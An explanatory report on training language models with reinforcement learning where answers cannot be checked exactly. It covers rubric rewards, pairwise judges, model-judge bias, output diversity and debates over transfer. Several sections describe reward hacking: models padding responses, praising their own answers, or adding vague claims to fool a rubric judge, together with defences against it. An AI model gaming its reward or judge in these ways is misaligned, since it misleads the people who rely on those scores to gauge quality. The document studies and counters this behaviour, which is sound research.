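GPT-5.2's low rating matches what its users had said. At a developer event in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that the model's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Altman said the company had limited bandwidth and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

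Altman's explanation is the economists' argument about teachers and test scores, applied to OpenAI. He described a shortage of the company's attention, not of the model's capacity. But he offered no measurements, and neglect alone should leave an ability unchanged, not make it worse. One possible reason for the decline is that GPT-5.2 never had GPT-4.5's skill. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 for its natural conversation and help with writing, and may have built GPT-5.2 from a different starting model. The training could also have caused some drift.

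Surge AI's ratings suggest that the weakness was temporary. A version of GPT-5.2 made for ChatGPT scored 991, 36 points more than the version OpenAI sold to developers, and GPT-5.5 scored 83 points more. Altman said he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. Surge AI's leaderboard doesn't include GPT-4.5, so it can't show whether OpenAI has managed this.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

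The most direct blind comparison, in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), is small. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model from the same company, both written from the same prompt.

Readers chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o in 60.0% of votes when GPT-5's reasoning length was set automatically, and in 62.9% at its high reasoning setting. They chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 in only 42.9%. None of these results differs reliably from an even split. The uncertainty range for R1 is 27.4% to 57.5%, which is consistent with either a serious loss or a modest gain.

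Comparing R1 with V3 is the better test of reasoning training because both started from the same pretrained model, though DeepSeek also gave them different training data. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many undisclosed ways, but comparing them is still useful because many users said that GPT-5 read "colder" than GPT-4o. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each story chose GPT-5's in about 69% of votes on empathy.

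Two readers agreed on the better story only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because most readers' overall choices followed their own priorities fairly consistently, with some caring more about engagement and others about emotion. All seven also agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better. With so much disagreement and only 20 pairs for each comparison, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a gradual flattening of prose.

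### When the judge is a model

In the same study, a judge built from several Llama and Qwen models favored reasoning models much more often than readers did. The researchers had selected the judge's settings that best matched people's ratings of 97 earlier stories. The judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while readers gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. It chose R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, although readers leaned toward V3.

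The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so sentence length can't fully explain the scores. Exposure to reasoning models' output can't fully explain them either, because most of the judge models came out before reasoning models were common. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that reasoning training almost always improves fiction.

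Surge AI found a similar problem with EQ-Bench, a popular creative writing leaderboard that uses a Claude model as its judge. The judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, less often than chance. In one case, a user wanted a story about starting college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct's version had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The human judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but EQ-Bench's judge strongly favoured Kimi's on almost every criterion.

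Surge AI sells human-made training data, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with automatic judges. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, tested three setups of model judges and found that their rankings matched human rankings only weakly and inconsistently.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of responses to open-ended requests. Reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less closely when the responses were of similar quality or people disagreed about them. Some of this is expected, because any two sets of scores correlate less when the real differences are small. But developers usually face these conditions when they compare a new model's prose with its predecessor's.

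Model judges also produced the conversation scores in Yin and colleagues' training experiments, and even judges that agree with each other can share a bias that people don't have. Quick votes by the public aren't ideal either. Surge AI points out that users of the public leaderboard LMArena often choose within seconds, which favours polished formatting and confident prose over coherent stories.

### Many answers, few ideas

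Models can also write well but all write nearly the same thing. Jiang and colleagues measured this by giving 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collecting 50 responses to each request from every model. They then compared the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

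Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low for judging a similarity of 0.8, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity of at least about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their pairs were therefore still more similar, but by less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

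Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers than the models. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses, because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues don't establish what causes the similarity. Reasoning training can't be the only cause, since the models with very similar answers include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't reasoning models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the cause in Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as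 a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model | Imitation | Preference training | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (ordinary) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the reasoning model's loss of variety came from imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and RLVR slightly reversed it. Reasoning training can thus make answers more alike, but mainly through the examples a developer chooses rather than the reward for correct answers. There were exceptions, such as grade-school math, where RLVR removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct model. Instruct also isn't a clean comparison, because its training started from a copy of Think that had already been trained by imitation.

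Switching off Think's reasoning did not bring the variety back, so thinking before answering isn't the cause. A different prompt can help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

Karouzos and colleagues also had each model write 16 stories from the same prompt. The pretrained model's stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and those from the finished Think and Instruct models were about as varied as 2.6. But a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were almost as varied as the pretrained model's, and the judge preferred them only about half the time. If the judge was right, reinforcement learning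 alone left storytelling roughly as it was, and the imitation and preference training that improved the stories also made them more alike.

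## How can reinforcement learning be used where answers cannot be checked exactly?

Researchers have tried several substitutes for an exact check, and most have improved models in experiments. If a question has a reference answer, a grading model can recognise the same answer in different words. If there is no reference answer, as with a short story, the reward has to come from a judgement of quality. Models trained on such judgements often learn to exploit them within a few hundred steps, though one recent method kept improving short fiction for about 1,300. This result weakens but doesn't refute the missing-reward claim, that no reward for such abilities can be good enough to train on at scale.

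### Starting from a reference answer

Many questions outside mathematics have a known answer that can be written in different ways, so a program that looks for a match will reject some correct responses. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question with the reference answer 4.9 J, where a rule-based verifier marked the equivalent response 4.9 N·m wrong.

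Researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to check answers. It reads the question, the reference answer and the new answer, reasons about whether the two answers match, and outputs true or false. The researchers collected about 230,000 training questions from websites, in subjects from physics to finance, and kept only those with answers written by people. They used Google's Gemini models to filter the questions and generate examples for training this checker.

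On 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, the small verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time and the rule-based one only 22.2%. Because the test included only answers considered correct, it measured how often each verifier wrongly rejects an answer but not how often it accepts a wrong one, a mistake that a model in training could exploit. The small verifier had a modest effect on training. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 58.1% for one trained with the rule-based verifier. The second model's score had levelled off by about step 60.

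Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a separate verifier. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning $z$ about a question $x$ and stops before giving an answer. The training program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ and calculates how likely the model was to write it. That probability is the reward:

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

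Suppose the model would give the reference answer 80% of the time after one piece of reasoning and 10% after another. Ordinary RLVR samples one answer after each and gives it a reward of 1 or 0, so the better reasoning sometimes gets no reward. VeriFree uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, giving 0.8 and 0.1. If only one wording is correct, the two methods have the same average reward, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training signal is no noisier. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% after training with a model verifier.

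Both methods still need a correct answer to every training question, usually written by a person. They are therefore useful for abilities that have simply gone unchecked, such as knowledge of chemistry or law, but much less useful for those that cannot be checked, such as story writing. Thousands of different stories could answer the same prompt well. Even after excellent planning, a model would have almost no chance of writing one particular reference story word for word, so VeriFree's reward would be close to zero.

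### Marking against a rubric

A rubric reward replaces the single correct answer with a list of things a good response should do. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is:

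$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. They weighted avoiding a common mistake at 0.9.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The table shows how two invented responses fare on four criteria adapted from that question's rubric.

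| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the test results show severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about the risks of correcting it too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45 |

Response A is more useful and gets the higher reward. Suppose that response C repeats A and adds a paragraph telling the doctor that the test results show severe acidosis. The doctor supplied those results and presumably knows this, so C is longer but no better. It still meets all four criteria and scores 1.00. If A and C were the only responses in a group, C would get a group-relative advantage of +1 and A would get −1, just as A would get +1 and B −1 in a group of those two. Dividing by the standard deviation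 makes a gap of 0.10 count as much as a gap of 0.45.

In that case the judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was flawed. A response can also mislead the judge into applying the rubric incorrectly. Response D might repeat B and add that its plan "takes full account of the risks of rapid correction", without naming any. If the judge counts this as a warning, the reward rises from 0.45 to 0.76.

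Rubrics nevertheless worked better than asking a judge for an overall mark without one. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations not used in training. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating out of ten, which generally worked better than adding up the weights.

| Basis for the judge's rating in training | HealthBench score (%) |
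|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference answer without a rubric provided most of the improvement over the simplest reward. The best rubrics also depended on reference answers, so this method still needs expert knowledge, though models seem able to turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as people can. In another comparison, rubrics without importance labels led to a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics, so the exact weights may not matter much.

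GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. But on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't depend on a judge's scoring, the rubric-trained model also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on overall ratings.

Developers can also use rubrics alongside exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that training with exact rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than training with either alone.

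### Choosing between two responses

Scoring a story out of ten is hard, but saying which of two stories is better is often easier. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, based its reward on such comparisons. The team started with about 200,000 pairs of responses where the preferred response was known. About 30,000 of the pairs concerned writing, and the team kept the clearest 10,000.

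They used these pairs to train a judge model with 32 billion parameters. The judge reads a request and two responses, writes principles that suit the request, criticises both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. During training, it was rewarded for giving the preferred response the higher score. The judge was therefore itself trained with RLVR, with past preferences as the reference answers.

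The training of the writing model then works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one request, such as 16.
2. The training program picks one of them at random as a temporary benchmark.
3. The judge compares every response with the benchmark. Those that beat it get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1.
4. The program discards the group if nearly all the results are the same.

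The pairwise judge chose the preferred response in only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday-writing pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%. An ordinary reward model, trained on all 200,000 pairs, was more accurate, at 64.7% and 62.8%. But when each was used to train the same pretrained model, the run with the pairwise judge scored higher on Jia and colleagues' own writing test, 3.84 against 2.83, and the run with the ordinary reward model began to produce gibberish. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the model that produced gibberish scored higher, 8.87 against 8.29.

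A judge's accuracy on existing responses therefore doesn't reliably predict how accurate it will remain when a model trains against it. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise judge may not explain the whole difference between them.

This time training started from a finished assistant that already wrote fairly well, and people compared the models on 166 requests. They preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge to the original assistant on 47 requests and the original on 13, with 106 ties. When they compared it with a version trained with the ordinary reward model, they preferred the pairwise-judge version on 28 requests and the other on 18, with 120 ties, which is too close to show a real difference.

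### Thinking before a chat reply

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model but lets the language model reason before it replies. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on about 7,500 real user requests. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a reply, and the reward model scored only the reply. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model with the same requests and reward but no reasoning.

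In the six main pairs, the thinking version scored 3 to 8 points higher on the average of three chat benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 35.8 without thinking and 44.0 with it. Both versions started below 20, so most of the improvement came from training with the reward model. The thinking version also scored higher on creative writing in five of the six pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, but lower on a test of general knowledge in four, by up to 5.5 points.

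These results suggest that long reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at conversation. Open models of similar size trained to reason mainly on math scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across the chat and writing tests. But language models judged the tests, so it is uncertain how much of the difference people would notice. The method needs a reward model already trained on a large set of human preferences, but no new human input for each request.

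### How training exploits a judge

The best-known evidence about training against an imperfect judge predates rubric rewards and comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers optimized language models against one reward model and measured the results with another, which stood in for true human preferences. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimizing past a certain point lowered the second model's score. The language model's responses were getting worse even though its reward from the first model was still rising.

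*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to judge models. It treats the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

A judge's score for a response can be written as $r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. The biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and responses that contain claims about their own quality. Random errors mostly cancel out over many responses, but biases don't. Suppose a response has a quality of 0.60 and gains 0.05 from bias, for a score of 0.65. If further training lowers the quality to 0.55 but raises the gain from bias to 0.35, the score rises to 0.90.

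*Writing-Zero* reports this kind of padding. When Jia and colleagues trained a pretrained model with an ordinary reward model, passages explaining or praising the response made up about 22% of the average response length. The share was about 4% when they trained with the pairwise judge instead.

Researchers can detect the problem with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes testing the model on unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, with responses scored by both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise further above the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's preferences. The procedure also records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects, which would reveal tricks like response D's. But the stronger judge can also misjudge quality,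 and the two judges may share some biases.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, observed the effect in fiction. They trained Qwen3-4B, a finished assistant, to write short stories against a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve after the early gains. The trained model also repeated phrases more often, and one of its stories contained a string of stray symbols mid-sentence.

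They then trained separate models on single criteria, such as plot coherence or character development. Each model kept getting better at its criterion over 200 steps. The overall quality of the stories improved for about 100 steps and then declined, even though each criterion described something that readers want.

### Defences against reward hacking

The simplest defence is to penalise padding. OpenAI does this in a test, HealthBench Professional, by adjusting scores for length. Ma and colleagues did something similar in training, with a penalty that grows as the final answer's length departs from the reference answer's. A length penalty would remove the advantage of response C above if it exceeded 0.10 for the extra paragraph. It would do little against response D, which needs only one extra sentence.

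Other defences change the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fooled a rubric's judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers, and researchers added criteria against this. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in rubrics and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training.

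Motwani and colleagues tried random omission in their fiction experiment, with mixed results. Random omission raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 chooses between pairs of stories. On another creative-writing benchmark with the same judge, the win rate fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

A stronger judge should be harder to fool in some ways, but the *Writing-Zero* results show that higher accuracy on existing responses isn't enough. The judge must also stay accurate on the new kinds of response that training produces.

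### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani and colleagues' own method changes the rubric in a planned order and uses pairwise comparisons. It depends on the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes, which they call the generation-verification gap.

A model writes several stories from one prompt and chooses the best. The gap is the average quality of the chosen story minus the average quality of a single attempt. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, stories that Qwen3 models chose from their own work beat single attempts more than half the time, even when the models had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

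For a choice between two stories, the gap is:

$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\big]$$

$|\Delta|$ is the difference in quality between the stories, and $q$ is the probability that the model picks the better one. Suppose one story has a quality of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing at random averages 0.5. A model that picks the better story 70% of the time averages 0.54, which is 0.04 higher, or 0.2 × 0.2.

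The gap is zero if all the model's stories are equally good or if it can't tell which is better. It is negative if the model tends to rate the worse story higher, as a judge that favours padding might. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small enough step improves average quality whenever the gap is positive. This may help explain why a judge that was right only 57.5% of the time was still useful in *Writing-Zero*. Small advantages add up over thousands of comparisons, provided that the judge's mistakes don't all reward the same trick.

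The method uses a frozen copy of the original model as its judge. At each step, the model being trained writes eight stories from the same prompt. The judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks. A new criterion is added every 100 steps, because overall quality had peaked at about that point in the single-criterion runs. The 13 criteria include plot, emotional effect and, added last, originality. The newest always has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With four criteria, for example, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each. A story that wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion and three of seven on each of the others gets a reward of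 0.64.

The table separates the effects of the two changes. The HealthBench column gives the improvement over the original model, in a version of the experiment with 13 medical criteria.

| Rubric | Judge's task | FictionBench win rate (%) | HealthBench improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Score each response | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Fixed | Compare pairs | 69.6 | not reported |
| Changing | Score each response | 55.7 | 13.4 |
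| Changing | Compare pairs | 73.9 | 14.6 |

Pairwise comparison accounted for most of the gain in fiction, while the changing rubric mattered more in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to verify, so a judge can score them consistently without comparing responses. For example, a judge can more easily tell whether a response lists a drug's side effects than whether a plot makes sense. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter. Three random orders produced FictionBench win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, at least as good as the researchers' designed order.

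The method also preserved more variety in the model's word choices. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable those choices are, ended at 93% of its original level, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric with individual scores.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 stories by the trained model with stories by the original. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, far above the 25% expected by chance. This is better human evidence than most studies of judged rewards offer. But the annotators did not compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the claim that the new method works better rests on model judges. Those judges disagreed somewhat about how much the stories had improved. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 59.2% of comparisons, but rated them slightly lower when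 it scored each story separately, 40.0 against 40.8.

The trained model still lost to larger models from the same family, although training raised its win rate from 12.1% to 40.0% against the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and from 1.8% to 27.9% against the 14-billion-parameter one. The method worked better on larger models. The trained model's win rate against its original version was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

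Adding a KL penalty, the usual way to protect a model's other abilities, reduced the benefit. On FictionBench, the win rate with the penalty was 50.5%, so almost none of the improvement remained. On the other creative-writing benchmark, the model kept more than half of its score gain, but its win rate fell from 69.3% to 55.0%. Developers who want to improve a model's stories without disturbing its other abilities might therefore need another safeguard, such as replaying general material during training.

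The method needs no new human ratings, but people still have to write the criteria, and the judge's preferences come entirely from its earlier training. Because the judge stays frozen, it may eventually be unable to tell which of two improved stories is better. The method also requires many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so using all 13 criteria takes at least 364 comparisons per prompt. Doubling the number of stories would more than quadruple that figure.

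### How long the gains last

Models have trained for much longer with exact rewards. R1-Zero trained with a verifier for about eight times as many steps as the model in Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiment. They say that earlier methods in which a model learns from its own judgements stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps.

The number of steps understates the difference, because R1-Zero's steps were much larger. On a generous reading of their settings, Motwani and colleagues' main run included about 83,000 judged stories, less than 2% of the number of answers the verifier marked for R1-Zero. The last criterion was added at step 1,200 and the run ended 100 steps later, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after long training on the complete list. If quality then declines as it did with single criteria, someone will have to keep writing new criteria.

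Methods based on reference answers fall in between. Zhou and colleagues trained their smaller models for about 4,000 steps to raise the probability the models gave to a reference answer, and got results about as good as those from training with a model verifier.

More data can also extend the gains from a judged reward. Yin and colleagues found that conversation kept improving as they added chat prompts and training steps, whereas 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in math and code. But their runs were short and relied on model judges.

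An exact reward also shows developers how training is going. If a model's success rate on new math problems rises from 40% to 60%, the model has almost certainly improved. With pairwise rewards, every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward stays at one half whether the stories are getting better or worse. Developers need readers or another judge to tell them which is happening. Motwani and colleagues' annotators compared only the trained model with the original, so we don't know whether readers would still have noticed any improvement between, say, step 800 and step 1,300.

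## Will gains in checkable work carry over to the rest?

As developers scale up reinforcement learning, abilities that lack an exact check could fall permanently behind mathematics and code, catch up after a delay, or improve along with them. Researchers disagree about which will happen. The results so far best fit a delay, because abilities have tended to improve soon after someone found a workable way to score them. A lasting gap is more likely where even experts can't reliably tell good work from bad. Safety researchers worry about this because some of their own work is hard to judge in this way.

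### The case that progress follows checkability

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

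Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his criteria, a task is easy to verify if:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality;
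- it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar list of conditions for how far an AI can "practice" a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). The AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Writing a short story meets the first two conditions but not the third. Negotiating a merger meets none of them, since the AI can't restart the talks with the other company after each attempt.

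Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it weren't easy to verify. The benchmark record therefore contains too few hard-to-verify tasks to show that AI does worse on them.

The fall in factual errors from o3 to GPT-5 is better evidence, as are the recent gains on HealthBench Professional. In both cases, the ability improved soon after a developer could measure it.

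The earlier rise in factual errors shows that being checkable isn't enough for a skill to improve. Simple questions of fact meet Wei's criteria about as well as math problems do, but a check affects training only if a developer uses it. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy added a similar point in a 2026 talk, saying that a model's abilities also depend on what the labs "happen to put into the mix". His example was the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Chess was just as easy to verify before that jump, so verifiability can't explain it.

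A check also does not have to be as accurate as Wei's list implies. Alibaba's pairwise judge was right only slightly more often than chance, but training with it still improved a model's writing.

Neither Wei nor Karpathy predicts a permanent gap. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks, but he points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key for a math problem or a good set of tests for a program. Preparation helps less with some tasks. For example, if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but someone still has to look up a less famous name. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

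### Transfer within a model

A more optimistic view is that training on enough checkable tasks will produce a generally capable model, so most other abilities won't need checks of their own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. If it is right, there should be little or no gap between checkable and uncheckable work.

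Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, disagree. They acknowledge that models already write well, but they think the better explanation is training on similar writing tasks, with feedback from people or the model's own criticism. The controlled experiments mostly support them, since training on math improved conversation much less than training on chat requests did. Some skill carries over, but probably not enough to replace direct training.

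Writing may be harder to supervise than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. They contrast it with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, but readers agreed fairly well about stories in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Still, a story that most readers enjoy has largely succeeded, whereas a scientific claim can convince every reader and be false.

Philosophy may be a better test of transfer, because it has no verifier and even experts rarely settle its main questions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith judged the leading models to be better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. That suggests AI can become good at at least some work that can't be checked. But the models had also read a great deal of philosophy in pretraining, so their skill may not have come from training on math and code.

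Stronger models could also become better judges, which would extend reinforcement learning to abilities that can't currently be checked. The fiction experiments give this some support, since larger models were better judges of their own stories and gained more from the training. But model judges have also disagreed sharply with human readers. A more capable judge doesn't necessarily share readers' taste, so developers need human readers to check.

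### Transfer through AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks gains in checkable work will carry over less directly. He accepts that today's AI is much better at checkable work. But he thinks AI research is checkable enough for AI to take over, and that automated researchers will then find ways to make AI good at everything else. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly by 2027.

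Patel's main example is mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel concedes that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics with the most verification, such as finding counterexamples. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without those abilities.

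He also argues that their absence matters less in AI research. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand mathematics better, so a new concept can be worth more than a long list of proofs. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can test by running an experiment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also considers AI research unusually verifiable, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

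A critic named Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures the right thing and resists reward hacking, and Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered with examples of scores that already exist or would be easy to create:

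- how well a model predicts text it has not seen;
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game;
- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity;
- how many open math problems it can solve.

These would be hard to fake, and they cover more than math and code, but none measures whether a model gives tactful advice or writes a good ending. Predicting text comes closest, because the text includes novels and letters, but a model can predict good writing without producing it on request.

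Patel also argues that methods developed for one task spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on high-school math and simple programming, and people now use them for many kinds of work. These examples show that a method can carry over to new areas, but they don't show that a trained model's skill does. A transformer trained to translate can't generate images until someone trains it on images. Likewise, the algorithm behind RLVR could work for prose, but researchers would still need a way to reward good prose.

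Patel therefore predicts a temporary lag, though he acknowledges that it is large now. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. Most of the evidence for his prediction comes from checkable work. He cites a finding by METR, an evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed in a year, largely because of AI. This is weak evidence about tasks that aren't well scoped.

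Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would speed itself up as much as Patel expects. In a debate hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of a runaway feedback loop within three years at 10% to 20%. Such a loop would require AI to keep making research much more efficient while computing power stayed fixed and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as on more horsepower.

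This is mainly an argument about speed, and it doesn't imply that checkable abilities will stay ahead forever. But if Erdil is right, Patel's route is slow, and each new field may have to wait for its own data and scoring methods. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics. That mistake is only weak evidence against his present view, though, since both sides should expect the fastest progress in mathematics.

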